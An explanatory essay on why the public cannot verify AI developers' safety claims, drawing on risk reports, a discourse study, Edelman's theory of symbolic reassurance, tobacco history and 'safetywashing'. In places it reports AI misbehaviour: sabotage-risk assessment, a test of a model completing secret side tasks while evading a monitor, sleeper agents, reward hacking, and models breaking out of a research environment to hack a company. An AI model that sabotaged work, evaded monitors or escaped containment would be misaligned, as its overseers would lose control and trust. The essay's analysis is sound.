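# How AI developers communicate safety to a public that cannot verify their claims

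## Why can the public not check what AI developers say about safety?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly tell the public how dangerous their products are and what they have done about it. A safety claim is a public statement that a system, safeguard or practice keeps some risk acceptably low. The risks range from a chatbot's medical errors to someone using a model to build a biological weapon. Most people who hear these claims cannot check them. Users, investors, insurers and legislators depend on evidence that the developers collect, hold and interpret themselves. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one side of a relationship knows something important that the other cannot observe.

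### Where developers make their claims

The best-known way developers communicate safety is the system card, which describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces it to the model card, a short note on a model's intended uses and test results. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages.

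In a safety framework, a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a risk report, a newer kind of document, the developer argues with evidence that the risk from its current models is at a stated level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all its models, including those that only its staff use, and assesses their safeguards as well as their abilities. Developers use blog posts to announce models or explain decisions to a wider audience. In interviews, executives make the case themselves, usually with much less evidence.

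A reader may have to go through several documents to follow a single claim. Google states in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model reached none of the company's "Critical Capability Levels". Samadi notes that a reader has to find a separate report to learn what those levels are and how Google tested for them.

### A product whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and can judge an experience good, such as wine, after consuming it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs well after a garage replaces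 a part still does not know whether the old part was faulty. The seller therefore often knows more than the buyer even after the sale, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) observe that markets for credence goods are prone to inefficiency.

Much of what an AI model does is an experience good, meaning that customers can judge its quality by using it. Someone who speaks Portuguese can find out in ten minutes whether a chatbot translates Portuguese well. Customers mostly can't judge safety this way. The same person can ask for instructions for making a nerve agent and see the chatbot refuse, but an attacker may try thousands of other phrasings, and one refusal is poor evidence of how the chatbot would respond to those. Customers also can't see what a model does when the company's engineers let it write code on internal servers.

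AI safety differs from the garage example in two ways. The driver bears the consequences of a bad repair, whereas a failed AI safeguard could hurt people who never used the product. A developer also may not know whether its own safeguards work, while the mechanic knows whether the old part was faulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the company's reviewers had nothing to alert them. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February, while the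 filters were still off, it had published a risk rating of "very low", and it now says the risk at that time was "low". This was an honest mistake, but no outsider could have caught it by reading the February report.

### What stands in the way of checking

The most obvious obstacle is lack of access. The public can use the models on sale, but it cannot inspect training records or logs of internal use, or try models that stay inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which appears to be more powerful than the company's top model and which Anthropic does not intend to release. What developers publish often leaves out the details that matter most to a sceptic. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test,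 whether its result carries over to other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point to legal liability as one reason companies withhold information, since a firm that disclosed its training data in full could face lawsuits over copyright or discrimination.

Even when a developer publishes a test result, someone has to interpret it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup, well beyond the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the threshold for stricter safeguards, but conceded that the margin was unclear. Whether that judgment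 was fair depends on how closely speeding up code resembles doing AI research, and very few people can assess that.

Some harms are hard to check even for experts with full access, because they are rare, slow or still to come. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of one in a thousand per year, but a developer puts it at one in a million. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% on the true figure and almost 100% on the developer's, so a quiet decade would favour the developer's estimate by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1. Experience can show how safe cars are because cars crash every day, but it provides very little evidence about a risk this rare.

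The system in use may also differ from the one that was tested. OpenAI warned in its o1 system card that the version on sale might not perform exactly like the near-final version it had tested. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate assessment can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and the software around them. Anthropic accepts much the same point about its own report. Because small amounts of further training can change a model's behaviour a good deal, the company treats nearly every newly trained version as needing at least a partial new assessment.

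### Trust and trustworthiness

People who cannot check a company's claim have to decide how far to rely on the company. Their trust in it is distinct from its trustworthiness, which depends on whether it is honest, competent and reliable. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her Reith Lectures of 2002 that more trust is the wrong goal, since trusting the untrustworthy does harm. People instead need to place trust well, which includes withholding it when it isn't deserved.

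Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how trustworthy the trusted party is. If the public has the same moderate confidence in a careful developer and a reckless one, its trust is not calibrated, even if the average level seems sensible. If a survey finds that trust in AI companies is rising, whether that is good news depends on whether the companies have earned it.

Developers sometimes acknowledge that the public cannot check their claims. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes of significant progress and adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve the problem, for two reasons. Some details should stay confidential, because a full description of a monitoring system would help people evade it and training methods are valuable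 trade secrets. Interpreting the remaining details takes expertise, which a longer document does not supply.

Samadi warns that a long, dense report may give readers confidence before they understand its limits, while a summary score gives them too little detail. OpenAI rated the overall risk of GPT-4o "medium" because the model scored medium on persuasion and lower in the other categories. Readers may well remember the rating and forget what OpenAI measured. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books.

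### One claim, step by step

The February report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows what checking would involve. In it, Anthropic argued that the model posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. By sabotage it meant a model using powerful access inside an organisation to tamper, of its own accord, with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by corrupting safety research results. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, received the unredacted report, asked the company more than two dozen questions, and published its findings in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

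The table breaks Anthropic's case into steps, each of which an outsider would have to confirm.

| Step in the argument | What an outsider would need to see | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no strong incentive to seek power | The training tasks, their scoring rules and the code behind them | Anthropic's staff. METR received further information about an automated scan of the tasks |
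| Tests turned up no dangerous hidden goals | Full test transcripts, logs of internal use, and evidence on whether the model recognised tests as tests | Anthropic's staff. The public had a summary and could run its own tests on the released model |
| The model could not have hidden such goals | Sabotage tests on a version trained to do as well at them as possible | Nobody. Anthropic relied on prompting, without that extra training |
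| The model could not carry out long, complex plans | Its results on tasks lasting days or weeks, and the staff survey behind Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic held the survey. Outsiders could time the released model on their own tasks, as METR did |
| Monitoring would catch an attempt | The logs and alerts, and a test of the monitors from end to end | Anthropic held the logs. Nobody had the test, because Anthropic had not run one |
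| The redacted passages hide nothing important | The five passages | Anthropic's technical staff and some outside reviewers, including METR |
| The conclusion still holds today | An up-to-date record of which models the company uses internally, and for what | Anthropic's staff |

Two of the seven steps call for evidence that did not exist, so full access would not have been enough. For other steps, the evidence existed but was thinner than the conclusion might suggest. To check the training tasks, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score each one from 0 to 100 for the risk that the task would encourage power-seeking, and none scored above 18. The scan failed on what Anthropic called a small minority of tasks. METR learned privately that this was 4% of tasks and that staff had looked over them by hand. The judgement about complex plans rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of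 whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

At least one of the published numbers was also probably wrong. On a test called SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This correction favoured the company, but it made METR slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

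METR still agreed with the overall rating, but it said several supporting claims were weak without further analysis, and it was "uncertain" whether the model could have hidden its goals. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence anyone could see. It thought publishing the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though METR would have released part of one.

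Readers could not infer from this that Anthropic's other ratings were sound. In its company-wide report the same month, Anthropic also rated the risk from models that automate research and development as "very low." METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which again drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. The two ratings look almost identical in the published text.

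Outside reviewers also can't count on having the same access each time. When METR's staff reviewed part of the August report, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

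## What do developers say when they tell the public their systems are safe?

Few people will read a 124-page system card. The public is more likely to encounter developers' safety claims in blog posts, help pages and press statements. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 such documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to see what the companies mean by safety and how they talk about it.

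### How the study worked

De and colleagues used chatbot market-share figures to choose the three companies. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of the words harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation or responsibility. They collected 25 results per company and screened out duplicates, product marketing and anything by outside authors. The final set contained 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research documents, all gathered by July 2025.

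They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording makes some arrangements look natural and gives some people authority. De drafted a list of labels, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", from a random sample of the documents. In each of two rounds, De and Lima separately labelled five more documents per company and revised the list. De then labelled the full set. Rhetorical features such as metaphors were identified in a further pass, and the team then compared the documents for patterns and omissions.

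The search terms shaped the results somewhat. Pages found by searching for "responsibility" will mention it, so what the companies say about it and what they leave out matter more than the fact that they bring it up. Some of the material is also old, including a post in which OpenAI calls GPT-4 its latest model.

### Shared responsibility and "surgical" rules

All three companies present safety as a duty that they share with users, governments and civil society. OpenAI writes in its charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Someone who is owed a fiduciary duty can normally sue over a breach, but nobody can sue on behalf of humanity. The phrase therefore sounds like a legal commitment, but the reader cannot enforce it.

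De and colleagues separate responsibility, a duty to take care in future, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They found that developers say a great deal about taking care and very little about who would face consequences for a failure. That omission matters most to readers who can't inspect the safeguards, because knowing who would face them would at least show who has a reason to prevent a failure.

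On governance, the companies describe their own committees and policies at length and ask governments to regulate lightly. Google warns that the wrong liability rules might "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic wants rules to be "as surgical as possible". Few people would object to precise regulation, so a reader can't tell from "surgical" which rules Anthropic would accept.

De and colleagues treat the phrase as resistance to oversight and paraphrase it as a request that rules not burden companies. That reading seems too strong, because Anthropic objects only to burdens that are "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand", and De and colleagues report that the companies supported enforceable rules on publishing risk policies and test results. A company might write such a sentence to weaken regulation, or because it fears that bad rules would discredit good ones.

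### Constant testing, expert stewards and moving targets

The companies describe risk management as a cycle in which they look for dangers, test models, add safeguards and learn from use. Anthropic's stated principle is that "any industry where there are potential harms needs evaluations." Readers learn from this that tests take place, but not how the model performed or what result would have stopped its release.

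Even a published result can support less than the company claims. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows how people use scores on GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to back inflated claims about general reasoning. Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic as saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which could be true even if every company's safeguards were poor.

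De and colleagues also found that the companies present themselves as the natural stewards of AI. OpenAI argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It names the advisers to its safety committee, including the retired US general Paul Nakasone. Anthropic announces new members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Readers can reasonably base their trust partly on who these people are, since anyone can look up a general's career, but a career doesn't show what the advisers saw or whether they ever overruled anyone.

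The companies describe safety as a process that never ends and involves the whole world. OpenAI writes, "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," and later incidents have shown this to be true. But the statement also lets the company present a failure as one of the lessons it told everyone to expect, and it hasn't said how much failure would mean it had broken its word.

Many of the metaphors developers use come from industries where accidents kill people. Anthropic notes that "Nuclear power stations have continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections", and that new aircraft go through extensive flight tests. Readers who have never seen an AI evaluation know that airliners rarely crash, and may extend some of that confidence to AI. They may forget that government inspectors can ground an aircraft or close a reactor. Anthropic's comparison can also be read as an argument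 that AI needs inspectors like these.

Google uses more everyday examples. A cleaning robot told to remove visible dirt quickly hides it under the carpet, and a robot barista throws the cup to save time. Both illustrate a real technical problem, in which a system meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose, though spilled coffee makes the problem look less serious than it could be.

### What a close reading can establish

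Reading the texts closely can show what all three rivals say and what they all omit. The finding that they are vague about accountability is probably the most solid of the six, because De and colleagues published their documents and anyone can check them for a clearer statement.

The method can't show that the companies are insincere. A careful developer and a cynical one could publish the same sentences, and De and colleagues had no internal documents to tell them apart. They also didn't study readers, so their work leaves open whether this language acts as symbolic reassurance, easing public concern whether or not the risk changes. They suggest surveys and experiments to study this.

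In places the paper goes further than its evidence. It concludes that talk of participation often hides engagement that is only symbolic, but showing this would take evidence about how the companies treat the people they consult. Some of its interpretations would also be hard to prove wrong. It counts Google's statement that self-regulation usually works best as a claim to authority, but it also counts Google's admission that leaving some decisions to companies would be "undemocratic", on the grounds that Google treats those decisions as exceptions. A comparison with drug makers or airlines would have helped, since large companies in any risky business may write like this.

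### Warnings and withheld models

Developers also tell the public that their systems are dangerous. In its *Safety and Security info sheet*, Anthropic describes "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions, and reward hacking, where a model finds ways to raise its score instead of doing the task. It presents both as findings of its own research, so customers who read about the hazards also learn that Anthropic is good at finding them.

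A warning can build credibility because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. People who hear a company admit to one problem may be more likely to believe it when it says another is under control. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises the model, since it has to be capable to be dangerous. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls frightening stories about AI "the best advertising money can't buy".

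The most prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release generally. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, and had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure.

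The model's system card also contained both reassurance and warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. (An aligned model does what its developers intend.) The two statements are compatible, and a reader who remembers only one will be misled, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

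In the AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the decision was too convenient for Anthropic. She noted that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. She said the company could justify withholding the model even from independent evaluators by calling this a public service, "when it simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

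Henry Ajder, an AI adviser quoted alongside her, disagreed. He did not see the announcement as security theatre and thought the claims appeared substantial.

The argument for withholding a tool that finds software flaws is that it helps whoever gets it first, and suppliers need time to repair their products before attackers can use it. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026) cites a technology executive, quoted by Anthropic, who said AI had crossed a threshold in the urgency of protecting critical infrastructure. Some security researchers thought withholding was a mistake. Gary McGraw, a veteran of the field, says in The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026) that the technology "is not too dangerous to release" and that hoarding it does not solve the real problem.

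Outsiders could check part of the claim. The Star reports that independent researchers soon showed that existing AI systems could find the same security holes. This is evidence against the idea that only Mythos could find them, though weaker evidence if the researchers already knew where to look. Outsiders would need to run the model to measure Khlaaf's missing error rates, however.

Releasing a model doesn't fully answer her objection either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of these later models' strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing systems.

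The dangers are real. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and announced that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework. A company can profit from a true warning, so the profit doesn't settle whether the warning is accurate.

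In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf also says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she has called the company's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, a filter against revealing them does nothing. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they can't verify whether it included nuclear secrets, and they can't verify the promise either.

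Critics disagree about what the warnings are for. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger helps developers avoid regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* also treats such talk as a strategy, unlike that of the tobacco companies, which from 1953 responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says instead that Anthropic uses fear to bring in strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with.

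Events in June 2026 fit neither theory very well. The US government, citing national security, barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone. Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance* partly blames Anthropic's reassurances, arguing that the company had praised its safety testing so much when it released Fable that officials were surprised when someone got round the safeguards.

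### Amodei on the "crisis of trust"

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of turning Americans against AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Baker said that Amodei's warnings had fed a backlash, particularly against data centres, and that Amodei should be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

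Amodei replied on X on 15 August that his messages had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades. He argued that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win them back, because most people now think it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, and he accepted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

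Until they do, Amodei wants to keep talking about the risks. He thinks honesty is right on the merits and, for public credibility, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring risks that people instinctively understand are real (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

He may be right about marketing. It is harder to say how much the warnings contribute, because surveys that find widespread distrust fit both his explanation and Baker's. His remedy also wouldn't show that AI is safe. Clinical trials could verify a cure for cancer fairly easily, but the cure would be evidence that AI is useful, and a company could produce it with a model whose safeguards against biological weapons didn't work. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) notes that he also endorsed a regulator like FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers, and this proposal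 comes closer to addressing the problem of checking safety claims.

Sacks replied that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would hold the United States back in competing with China. Kahn thought this was a false choice, because San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) agrees with Baker about the messaging. By the 1930s, airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance work, because these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people, the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe". Gioino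 thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake. It ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voiceover asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first thought the advertisement was satire.

Some AI developers borrow metaphors from aviation to describe safety, though airlines themselves keep safety out of their advertising. Airlines don't need to say much about it, because regulators inspect them and the public hears about crashes. If AI companies stopped discussing risk, the public would lose one of its few sources of information, however imperfect.

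TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* raised a simpler objection, asking whether people are wrong to be suspicious given how much the US military and law enforcement now rely on AI. If they aren't wrong, their distrust is reasonably well calibrated, and reassuring them without changing anything would make it less so.

Others looked at Amodei's incentives. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* observed that the admission came as Anthropic prepared a stock-market listing, at a price based on the assumption that those results will arrive. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reported that Amodei appeared in a November video tied to the listing and predicted cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness in less than ten years. Marcus, a longstanding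 critic of the industry, compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. Amodei may believe his forecast, and a sincere forecast is not fraud, but three months earlier he had said that most people think promises very close to this one are deceptive.

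## How can reassurance calm people without changing the risk?

In the 1950s the American political scientist Murray Edelman tried to explain why people put up with laws that failed them. Economists kept finding that statutes against monopolies and high utility prices gave consumers little protection, yet few consumers protested. Edelman gave his explanation in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) and developed it in a book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964).

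Edelman used "quiescence" to mean the absence of protest. He preferred the word to "apathy" because protest is easier to observe than a state of mind. A group may keep quiet because it doesn't care, sees no hope of change, or is satisfied. Edelman thought political scientists had neglected the satisfaction people get from signs that someone has dealt with a threat. People want these signs as well as resources, such as lower prices, and a government can supply the signs without the resources.

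### Edelman's mechanism

Electricity prices were one of Murray Edelman's examples. Households fear that the power company will overcharge them, but they have no way of working out a fair price. They are numerous but unorganised, while the company has precise information and knows exactly what it wants. In private life, Edelman wrote, people "can check their acts and assumptions against the consequences", whereas politics reaches most of them as pictures in the news (quoted in Econlib's *Murray Edelman*, 2006).

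The state then sets up a commission to keep prices fair. Politicians announce it, newspapers cover its hearings, and households conclude that someone is looking after them and stop paying attention. The company asks the commission for a higher rate and often gets it. If the company had raised prices on its own, customers would have protested, as they did in the late nineteenth century before the commissions existed. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, argued that people accept increases they would otherwise resent when an agency approves them.

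A reassuring statute could therefore leave consumers worse off than no statute. Edelman wrote that such statutes permit "greater claims upon tangible resources by the organized groups", in a passage quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman noticed that the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed American broadcasters, spoke most emphatically of public service when it was letting fewer owners control a local market. The claim that such statutes hurt consumers is the boldest part of his theory and the hardest to establish, because high prices under a commission don't show what prices would have been without one. Consumers who thought prices would have been even higher without the commission may have been right.

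Edelman thought officials could reassure the public without lying. He wrote in 1973 that they want reassurance too, and that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. A gesture could also be reassuring without succeeding, because anxious people wanted to believe that their leader could cope. He pointed to surveys in which a president's popularity rose after dramatic action even when the action failed, as John F. Kennedy's did after the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

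### When it should work

Edelman expected symbols to work where many people are anxious and the facts are ambiguous, but to fail where people can see the result for themselves, as residents who want a traffic light can. One act can therefore reassure people at a distance from a problem while doing nothing for those living with it. Civil rights laws comforted affluent white liberals, he wrote, but Black Americans in the cities judged progress towards equality by their daily lives, which those laws had changed very little.

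This gives a testable prediction about AI. A developer should be able to calm fears about biological weapons fairly easily, because few people can judge whether a safeguard against them works. It should have much more trouble calming fears about jobs, because an illustrator who has lost her clients knows it from her own experience.

Edelman's cases also differ from AI in who does the reassuring. In most of them, the government reassured the public and private companies benefited. AI developers mostly vouch for themselves, and Edelman's argument about electricity prices implies that companies reassure people less effectively than officials do. That would give developers a reason to want governments to join them when they make promises.

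### How organisations come to produce symbols

Murray Edelman said little about what happens inside the organisation that makes the gesture. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an account that doesn't require anyone to plan a deception. An organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency, and it gains legitimacy by having the departments, policies and professionals that society expects. If these fit its daily work badly, the organisation keeps them anyway and lets the work depart from them. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal policy and actual practice decoupling.

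They expected the gap to be widest where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, and a government can take a bad one off the road, but it is much harder to discredit a school's graduates. Organisations like schools tend to measure activity and neglect results. Hospitals, in their example, record treatments and try to ignore cure rates. A developer would be doing the same if it announced how many hours its testers had spent attacking a model but not how many attacks still worked.

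Meyer and Rowan also predicted that these organisations would keep inspection to a minimum, since a close look would put the gap on record. Outsiders often go along with this and assume good faith. Here AI doesn't entirely fit. Anthropic let METR criticise its sabotage report in public, which is odd behaviour for a company with only a façade to protect. (Inspection can turn into a ceremony too, a problem for audits in particular.)

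Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and Murray's daughter, studied what happens when courts accept the façade. After the American civil rights laws of the 1960s, employers adopted anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal staff evaluations. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of these measures that an employer did not discriminate. They deferred most when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that nobody could observe.

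She called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to decide what counts as obeying it. The study covers judges, who hear evidence from both sides and have time to consider it. If they take a policy as proof of good conduct, a newspaper reader probably will too, though the study didn't test that. Deference is sometimes justified, because some grievance procedures work.

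One reviewer of Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for everyone else. AI safety has had all three. Edelman's colleague Stryker (2023) writes in *Remembrances of Lauren B. Edelman both personal and professional* that, as a remedy, Edelman proposed that courts demand proof that a policy works in the particular organisation before them, not just evidence that such policies usually work.

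### The "Frank Statement" of 1954

The tobacco industry provides the best-documented case of a company promise meant to calm people. Two surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a medical article confirmed the link in 1950. Newspapers then reported mouse experiments that supported it. On 4 January 1954 the industry replied with a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, 1954), which ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans. It introduced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) to the public and listed 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors.

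In *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, as published by PBS, the cigarette companies said that distinguished authorities saw many possible causes of lung cancer and no proof that smoking was one of them. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." In response to public concern, they pledged money for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and a joint industry group to organise it. A scientist of national repute would run the research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in cigarettes.

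The companies' chief executives had planned this with John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to create doubt. They had reason to know there was little basis for that doubt. In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds had surveyed the research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The claim that there was "no proof" was perhaps still arguable in January 1954, but it became indefensible as the evidence grew, and the companies kept making it for decades.

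Most of Murray Edelman's conditions were present: a frightening threat, statistics that few readers could assess, millions of unorganised smokers, and a visible committee. The tobacco companies went further than his theory requires by paying to prolong the ambiguity, which he treated as a feature of the situation.

Outsiders established the health risk of smoking without the tobacco companies' help. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report on the hazards. Finding out what the companies had known took much longer. The first research based on their internal documents appeared in 1995, and according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, it showed that the industry had known its products were carcinogenic and addictive. A British company's planning document from 1989 showed that tobacco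 companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels didn't work. The companies promoted these agreements to keep out binding rules and to gain access to governments.

Two settlements in 1998 and a later federal ruling made the rest of the files public by requiring the tobacco companies to release the documents they had handed over in court (*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*). The US Justice Department sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to publish corrections about decades of deception. After years of appeals, the first corrections ran on television and in newspapers in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), almost 64 years after the "Frank Statement".

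The effect of the advertisement itself is harder to determine. About 40% of Americans still smoked in 1964, but addiction and the industry's heavy cigarette advertising may also explain this, and there was no similar country without the reassurance to compare with. The case is strong evidence of what the companies intended, but weaker evidence of what readers believed.

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers publicise many of their products' dangers. But outsiders cannot check claims about the risk of a rare catastrophe by counting cases, whereas epidemiologists could disprove the tobacco companies' claim by counting deaths.

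### "Safetywashing"

In 2022, a writer on a forum for AI alignment researchers proposed the term "safetywashing" by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company look more environmentally friendly than it is. The post opened with the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on maintaining a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. The post's AI example was a start-up that wanted to train models to operate every piece of software and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The writer guessed that the project did harm, but admitted knowing only what was on the company's website.

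A second forum post, in 2023, defined the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a company's priority, when it isn't. In its examples, a company might choose whichever idea of safety is most convenient, say "safety" when it means that a chatbot is polite, or set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. The post warned that this takes away the incentive to do real safety work, because a company that already gets credit for safety has less to gain from doing the work.

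Both writers wanted to protect people who worried about catastrophic AI and might take a job at the wrong company. Later that year, critics with nearly the opposite concern began using the word. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied it to the November meeting of governments and technology companies that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. AlgoSoc argued that the talk of catastrophe was itself safetywashing because it drew attention away from documented harms. It also said that the guest list left out groups already suffering those harms and that world leaders lent the companies legitimacy. So two people who both accuse a developer of safetywashing may disagree about which risks are real.

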